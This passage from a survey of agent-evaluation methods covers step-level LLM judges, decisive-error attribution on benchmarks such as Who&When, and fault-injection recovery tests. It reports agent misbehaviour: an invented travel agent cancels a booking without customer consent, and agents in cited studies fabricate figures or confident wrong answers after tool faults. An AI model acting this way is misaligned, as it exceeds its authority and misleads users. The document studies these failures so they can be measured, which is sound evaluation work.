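The gap is large, but the figures behind it count only the errors that a judge flagged, so they don't show how many it missed. The single pass also couldn't process 6% of the GAIA traces and 23% of the SWE-bench traces because they were too long. Madvil and colleagues work at Deepchecks, a company that makes evaluation software, and were testing their own system. They also found inconsistencies in TRAIL's labels. When an agent repeatedly sent malformed arguments to a page-scrolling tool, annotators sometimes blamed the model call that produced the arguments and sometimes the tool call that received them.

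A judge scoring one span needs to see the rest of the run. Step 4 of the invented run looks correct unless the judge also sees the policy and the earlier messages. In *iOSWorld* (2026), a benchmark for phone agents, one judge scored each screenshot separately and kept the best score. It agreed less with people (kappa 0.51 to 0.61) than a judge that saw the whole run, mainly because it was too lenient. Madvil and colleagues' own example needs both span checks and whole-run checks. An agent failed to find two figures in a video and made them up. The span checks caught the malformed tool calls, the whole-run checks caught the poor search and the repeated failures, and both caught the invented answer.

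Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Answer*, supply the context in a more compact form. Their method, TRACE, keeps an "evidence bank" of every tool call with its input and result. A judge then produces three scores:

- Efficiency is the share of the collected evidence that the final answer needed.
- Hallucination is the share of steps whose reasoning the earlier evidence doesn't support.
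- Adaptivity is whether the agent found a sensible alternative after a tool failed.

Kim and colleagues inserted flaws into correct trajectories and measured how often the judge identified them. On one of their two datasets, the evidence bank raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on efficiency from 81% to 94% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 56% to 70%. Gains on the other scores were smaller, and accuracy fell slightly in two of the 20 comparisons. Inserted flaws may be easier to spot than natural ones.

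In the invented run, TRACE would detect the pointless flight search. It could also penalize the retry at step 6, because its adaptivity score rewards switching to another tool. None of its scores covers policy, so it would miss the unauthorized cancellation unless the agent's reasoning included a false claim of confirmation.

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ClawTrack*, give the judge a detailed rubric for each of 320 tasks. It scores every turn from 0 to 1 on goal alignment (g), efficiency (e), use of information (i) and verification of results (v), and combines them as

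turn score = g × (0.4e + 0.4i + 0.2v)

A turn that pursues the wrong goal therefore scores close to zero, however well the agent carries it out. In one run, an agent looking for a volume calculation in a university paper opened an irrelevant page on turn 3 and scored 0.3 × (0.04 + 0.08 + 0.10) = 0.066. It recovered and answered correctly, and its average over six turns was 0.662. A separate safety check handles faults like the unauthorized cancellation. For example, an agent that deletes to-do items without asking first gets a task score of zero.

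The judge's scores agreed well with human scores (kappa 0.851, compared with 0.874 among human raters), but the comparison covered only 50 turns. Four judge models gave fairly similar scores, with an average correlation of 0.81, which suggests that the rubric limits how much the scores depend on the choice of judge model.

Judging every step this way adds about 21% to the input tokens the agent uses. In OSWorld-Pro, GPT-5.6-Sol cost about $250 for 305 tasks, or 82 cents each. The smaller GPT-5.6-Luna cost 5 cents per task, but it scored only 52.8 on judging whether a step made progress, compared with 74.7 for Sol. These costs are small compared with 5 hours of human work, but they add up quickly for a team that runs thousands of tasks after every change to its agent. It therefore makes sense to check steps with code where possible and to judge a sample of the rest.

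### Whether step labels help to choose between runs

Step labels are hardly worth collecting if they only repeat the verdict on the whole run. To test whether they do, Fan, Chen and colleagues had judges choose the best of eight runs for each GAIA task. They compared four rules: choose the first run the judge thinks succeeded, the run with the most +1 steps, the run with the highest share of +1 steps, or use step labels to choose among the runs the judge thinks succeeded. The figures show how often the chosen run was correct.

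| Judge | Verdict only | Verdict, then steps | Most +1 steps | Highest share of +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 37.7% | 43.4% | 41.5% | 47.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 35.9% | 50.9% | 45.3% | 49.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47.2% | 49.1% | 37.7% | 45.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 56.6% | 64.2% | 50.9% | 54.7% |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 56.6% | 58.5% | 49.1% | 54.7% |

Adding step labels to the verdict helped with all five judges. The number of tasks is not stated, but every percentage in the table matches a whole number of tasks out of 53. If the set has 53 tasks, the rise from 56.6% to 64.2% is four tasks, from 30 to 34. Chance could explain that gain, since a sign test would give p = 0.125 even if the two rules differed only on those four tasks. For DeepSeek-V3.2 without reasoning and for Gemini, the gain is a single task. The gain of eight tasks for Qwen3-30B-Thinking is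 harder to attribute to chance, but that judge started from the lowest score in the table.

Other rules sometimes did better than the combined rule. Qwen3-30B-Instruct chose best when it used only the share of +1 steps. For the two DeepSeek judges and Gemini, step labels alone did worse than the verdict alone. Majority voting, which needs no judge, reached 49.1%, matching or beating the combined rule for two of the five judges. A perfect selector would have reached 77.4%.

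The propagation rule mattered at least as much as the labels. When the judges assessed each step independently, the combined rule lost seven tasks with DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking and three with Gemini, but gained two with DeepSeek-V3.2. Propagation seems to help only when the judge can follow an error through the run.

Stronger evidence comes from training. Wu and colleagues collected about 20,000 runs by three frontier models and fine-tuned three Qwen3 models on 5,000 correct runs, chosen either at random or by process score. The task score is a better test than their headline measure because it depends on the result, while the headline measure requires a good process score from the same judge used to choose the runs. Choosing runs by process score instead of at random raised the task score from 0.326 to 0.410 for the smallest model, from 0.479 to 0.569 for the middle model and from 0.551 to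 0.637 for the largest. All the training runs had reached the right result, so the step scores must have carried some further information. Some of that information may have been about which tasks were easier or which of the three frontier models produced the run.

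## Finding the cause of a failure and testing recovery

A judge can correctly label a step as wrong even if the run would have failed without that mistake. To show that the step caused the failure, evaluators have to work out what would have happened if the step had been correct. They can correct the suspected step in a failed run and check whether the run then succeeds, which helps to explain that particular failure. They can also insert an error into a task that the agent normally completes and check whether the agent recovers, which shows how it handles problems it may meet again.

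### The decisive error

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, defined the cause of a failure, or decisive error, as the earliest step whose correction would make the run succeed. Let Z(τ) be 1 if run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Let τₜ be the run that results from replacing step t with a correct action and letting the agents continue from there. Step t is decisive if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τₜ) = 0.

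If the success criterion requires the customer's consent, the invented run fails, and step 4 is the decisive error because the run would have passed if the agent had asked and the customer had agreed. The flight search at step 3 isn't decisive, since removing it wouldn't change the outcome. Because the first error in a run may not be the decisive one, a judge with high first-error accuracy may still be poor at finding causes.

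The Who&When benchmark has 184 failed runs by multi-agent systems. An algorithm assembled the agent teams in 126 runs, and people designed them in the other 58. Annotators read the logs and marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. Their labels therefore depend on human judgment of what a correction would have done, and the annotators were unsure about 15% to 30% of the labels.

Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of searching a log with an LLM:

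- All at once: the judge reads the whole log and names the step.
- Step by step: the judge reads one more step at a time and stops at the first one it considers decisive.
- Binary search: the judge decides which half of the log contains the error, then which half of that half, until one step remains.

Their headline figures were 53.5% for naming the responsible agent and 14.2% for naming the exact step. These figures are now mainly of historical interest, but the simplest method, reading the whole log at once, still does poorly with newer models. In *DeFA*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) repeated all three searches with GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max. Reading the whole log at once found the exact step in 15% to 18% of runs, compared with 22% to 27% for reading step by step and 32% to 38% for binary search. It did often find the right part of the log, coming within three steps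 of the error in 61% to 73% of runs.

### The best results in 2026

Later mistakes are often easier to see than the error that led to them. In one Who&When run, an agent retrieved a correct table of film rankings at step 12. The decisive error came at step 16, when another agent misread the table, but the wrong count the system reported at step 19 is easier to notice.

*FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) looks for the cause of a failure by tracing which steps used the results of which others. It first works out how the task should go without looking at the intermediate steps, so that it doesn't adopt the agents' mistaken reasoning. It then rules out suspected steps whose effects never reached the final answer, and considers whether fixing each remaining one would have been enough to prevent the failure. DeFA also maps dependencies.

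Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026) present a method called SOAP in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*. SOAP gives each step a suspicion score based on an open model's internal representations, rather than asking a model for a verdict. It then passes part of that score back to the earlier steps that the model attended to. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) simply prompted recent frontier models in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*.

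The table shows exact-step accuracy on Who&When. DeFA reports only a pooled figure. The other pooled figures are calculated here by weighting each subset by its size.

| Method | Runs tested | Algorithm-generated | Hand-crafted | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FALAT, best model for each subset | All | 46.0% | 29.1% | about 41% |
| SOAP, Qwen3.5-9B | A held-out half | 47.6% | 34.5% | about 43% |
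| Prompting, Opus 5 | Apparently half | 50.8% | 35.7% | about 46% |
| Prompting, GPT-5.6 Terra | Apparently half | 52.4% | 35.7% | about 47% |
| DeFA, GLM-5.2 | All | – | – | 52.7% |

DeFA has the highest pooled score. In its own experiments, it beat the strongest of seven other methods by 7.6 to 9.8 points on the same runs with the same three models. FALAT was not among the seven and used different models from DeFA, so the gap between them in the table may not come from the methods.

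The other differences are too small to support a ranking. The prompting percentages match whole numbers out of 63 and 28 runs, so a single hand-crafted run changes a score by 3.6 points. GPT-5.6 Terra, with no special method, is within a few points of DeFA. Even the best result misses nearly half of the decisive errors, so the named step is useful to a developer mainly as a place to start reading.

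### When several corrections would work

Suppose a customer has two bookings. The agent opens the wrong one, asks "Shall I cancel your booking?" without naming the flight, gets a yes, and cancels the wrong trip. Either opening the right booking or reading the flight details back to the customer would have prevented the failure. Who&When's rule picks the earlier mistake, opening the wrong booking, as the cause.

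*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different rule for TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failures. The decisive step is the point at which failure became inevitable. If a later step was supposed to catch an earlier mistake and missed it, the later step is the decisive one. The vague question is therefore decisive if the agent was supposed to check the details there. Both labels are reasonable, and each suggests a different repair, but accuracy under one rule isn't comparable with accuracy under the other. Annotators using the TraceElephant rule still disagreed about some cases. Their agreement on the step was 0.64 by Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, as kappa does.

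In other runs, correcting a single step is not enough. An agent that cancels without consent and also forgets the refund will still fail if someone fixes only one of those mistakes. For such cases, Rafi and colleagues define a decisive set as the smallest group of steps that would make the run succeed if all of them were corrected.

### Rerunning from a corrected step

A decisive error is defined by what would have happened if the step had been different. The most direct way to test for one is to restore the environment to its state just before the suspected step, replace the step and let the agent continue. This requires a saved copy of the database, files and conversation from that moment. A log is not enough, because it can't reverse changes such as a cancelled booking.

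One successful rerun proves little, because the same agent can get different results on the same task. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026), models repeated the same tasks with nothing changed, and two runs by the same model ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. A team therefore needs several reruns with the correction and several that keep the original step. If eight of ten corrected reruns succeed and only one of ten uncorrected reruns does, the step very probably mattered. If seven of the ten uncorrected reruns also succeed, the original failure was due more to chance later in the run.

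TraceElephant includes replayable environments. When Chen and colleagues let an attribution agent rerun the system from its candidate steps, its step accuracy rose from 30.3% to 33.3%, which means it identified the correct step in about seven more of the 220 failures. Complete logs made a larger difference, as accuracy fell from 30% to 17% without the agents' inputs and the system description. A team with limited time should probably record full prompts before it builds a replay system.

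### Measuring recovery

Fault injection, which means deliberately making a tool fail or return bad data, needs a fault-free baseline. Suppose an agent solves 90 of 100 tasks when every tool works. Evaluators then make one tool call fail, at a fixed step, in each of those 90 tasks, and the agent solves 72. Its recovery rate is 72/90, or 80%. Dividing by 100 would give 72%, because it would include the 10 tasks that the agent failed even when every tool worked.

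Some of the 18 losses may not come from the fault. If the agent solves only 81 of the 90 on a second fault-free attempt, ordinary variation could account for nine of the losses.

Kraishan ran an experiment of this kind on 24 multi-step tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a tool-use benchmark whose environments are working programs. The experiment tested six models, one reasoning and one non-reasoning from each of the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families, none of them recent. Three kinds of fault produced an error message. The fourth was silent, meaning the call succeeded but returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number off by 20% to 60%. Kraishan ran 1,920 trials, including fault-free ones, and dropped the 226 in which the planned fault never occurred.

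Each trial received four separate scores:

- Noticing: the agent's next message treats the result as a problem.
- Replanning: its next action differs from the one that failed.
- Recovery: the final state matches that of a separate fault-free run by the same model.
- Repetition: the agent calls the same tool three or more times in a row after the fault.

| Condition | Noticing | Recovery | Repetition |
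|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 26.8% | 63.3% | – |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% | 21.4% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% | 12.5% |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% | 17.6% |
| Plausible wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% | 22.2% |

Agents noticed 91.3% of the faults that came with an error message but only 58.8% of the silent ones. They also reported a problem 26.8% of the time when the call had worked (top row). Only the missing tool clearly reduced recovery. The other three rates are within the normal variation between runs.

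The separate scores also show that reasoning models noticed problems 9.3 points less often than their ordinary counterparts, changed their next action 10.4 points more often, and recovered about equally well. An LLM judge decided whether an agent had noticed a problem, and its decisions matched a human's on 85.9% of a sample (kappa 0.69).

Replanning isn't always desirable. In the invented run, the agent recovers at step 6 by sending the same refund request again, so it scores 1 for recovery and 0 for replanning. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, distinguish temporary errors, after which the agent should retry the same call, from errors that require a different call and errors that require the agent to stop and tell the user. They add that a timeout doesn't prove that an operation failed, so a retry could pay a refund twice.

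The 60.4% recovery rate for silent faults can include runs in which the agent read a wrong value and told the user something false but left the database in the correct state. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) graded final answers instead, across 2,100 runs with faults. When a tool returned only part of the data, agents gave a confident wrong answer in 38.3% of runs. One agent added up half the rows of a table and reported revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. When the system denied permission, agents admitted in 78.1% of runs that they had no result.

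The four agents in that study answered correctly in 19% to 68% of the runs with faults. These shares include tasks that an agent might have failed even without a fault, so they correspond to the 72% in the example above, not the 80%.

An agent can recover from a tool fault and still fail to correct its own mistakes. In step 6 of the invented run, the agent fixes the failed refund but not the missing confirmation. The run had one tool fault and one agent error, so a combined recovery rate of 50% would hide which one the agent fixed. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) simulates an agent error by inserting a valid but wrong argument into a call, then compares the result with a clean run of the same task. A team could test the travel agent by inserting an unconfirmed cancellation and checking whether the agent tells the customer.

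### Whether recovery advice helps

An obvious remedy for poor recovery is to tell the agent what to do after a fault. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) tested this on agents that had to read files, open one issue and write a report in GitLab, a platform for managing software projects. When an agent tried to finish with steps outstanding, it received either advice that listed those steps or a neutral reminder to take one more turn. Both messages allowed an extra turn, so the comparison separates the effect of the advice from that of the second chance.

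Gupta planned 1,944 runs, but a third used an older form of advice and are excluded from this comparison. Relative to the neutral reminder, advice changed the success rate by -8.33 percentage points for GPT-4o mini, 0.00 for GPT-4.1 mini and +1.06 for GPT-4.1. Some runs for the two GPT-4.1 models had no usable outcome. Depending on how those runs would have ended, the GPT-4.1 figure could be anywhere from -4.63 to +11.11, so neither GPT-4.1 model's result shows whether advice helped. The success rates also include fault-free runs and runs that no agent could complete, so they are not recovery rates.

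For GPT-4o mini, advice turned failure into success in two pairs of runs and success into failure in 20. In all 20 of those failures, the agent hit a rate limit that would have lifted within one or five seconds, made no further tool calls and reported that it couldn't finish. The advice ended with "If any required step remains blocked, report incomplete", which may have encouraged the agent to stop, although the experiment can't isolate that sentence's effect.

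Advice also hurt a newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, which did worse with it in 17 pairs and better in none. All 17 losses occurred during bursts of server errors. A revised policy, which also told agents what had already been executed, later produced 161 correct final states in 192 runs, compared with 142 for neutral feedback. Advice can evidently help or hurt, so a team should compare it with a neutral reminder before deploying it.

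### When a fault-injection test is valid evidence

Suppose the payment service in the invented run had replied "success" without paying anything, and the agent had told the customer that the refund was complete. The agent might have already looked up the refund, found none, and ignored that result, or it might never have checked. A simple count of misled agents would combine these two errors.

He, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SSCBench*, argue that a test shows an agent ignored contrary evidence only if the evidence contradicts the false information and the agent saw it before first using that information. It isn't enough that the agent could have looked. They ran 1,191 tests with faults on τ-bench's retail and airline tasks, using only faults that an agent could detect in time through ordinary tool calls. Each agent had to solve a task without a fault before it faced the faulty version.

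One fault blocked a change to a flight reservation while the tool reported success. The main analysis covered 141 runs with this fault, and agents relied on the false report in 101 of them. In only 17 of those 101 runs had the agent already seen that the reservation was unchanged. In 27 it saw this afterwards, and in 57 it never did. All 101 runs show that a false success message can mislead these agents, but only the 17 show an agent relying on the message despite contrary evidence.

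Most of the risk of being misled came from not checking the reservation. GPT-5.6 Luna read the reservation first in all 29 of its runs and was misled once, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro never read it and was misled in all 30. In a separate comparison, removing a cue to read the reservation back raised the number of misled runs from 76 to all 115.

The final message is also a poor guide to whether the agent avoided the error. In 26 of the 27 runs where the evidence arrived late, the agent had stopped endorsing the false report by the end, but only after relying on it.

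### From injected errors to natural ones

Injected errors are useful for testing attribution because the correct answer is known in advance. Who&When Pro, a 2026 successor to Who&When, has 12,326 runs with injected errors, according to *CatchBench* (2026). With the same three models, DeFA found the exact step in 76% to 80% of 300 sampled text runs from Who&When Pro, but in only 49% to 53% of the natural failures in Who&When. Injection may not explain the whole gap, because the benchmarks also differ in their tasks and agents, and some Pro runs have several accepted answers.

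Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found that inserted errors can leave traces in the text. For ALFAgent, one of the agents in Who&When Pro, a simple word-based classifier found the faulty step in all 311 runs. It read each step in isolation, so it couldn't have checked any step against the rest of the run. In all but one run, injecting the error had also removed the agent's reasoning from every later step. Judges trained on these runs scored nearly 100%, but lost 31 to 99 points when Xu and Gao filled in the missing reasoning. Untrained judges lost at most 9 points.

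AFTraj, another benchmark, contains both kinds of failure. The table shows how often each method found the first faulty turn.

| Method | Injected errors | Natural failures |
|---|---|---|
| Word classifier, one turn at a time | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Classifier on a model's internal states | 77.8% | 30.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.1% | 54.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63.9% | 54.5% |

The method that does best on injected errors does far worse than both prompted models on natural failures. The kind of task may contribute to this, since all the coding failures in the test are injected and most of the natural failures come from other agent tasks. Among those other tasks alone, the two classifiers' drops from injected to natural failures were much smaller and could be due to chance.

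Natural failures can be easier to diagnose than injected ones. *DataTrace* (2026) compared injected faults in data pipelines with ten real incidents. GPT-5 found the cause of 43% of the injected faults and 70% of the real ones. GPT-5 mini ranked second and GPT-4o mini third on both sets, though the models' scores differed between the sets. Almost all the real incidents were logic mistakes that produced no error message, whereas the injected set included many other kinds of fault.

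A team can use injected errors to rule out attribution methods that fail even when the tester knows the true cause, but it needs labelled failures from its own agent to estimate how often a method will be right. An average recovery rate is similarly limited because it depends on which faults the tester chose. It is better to report recovery separately for each fault and weight the results by how often each one occurs in the team's own logs.
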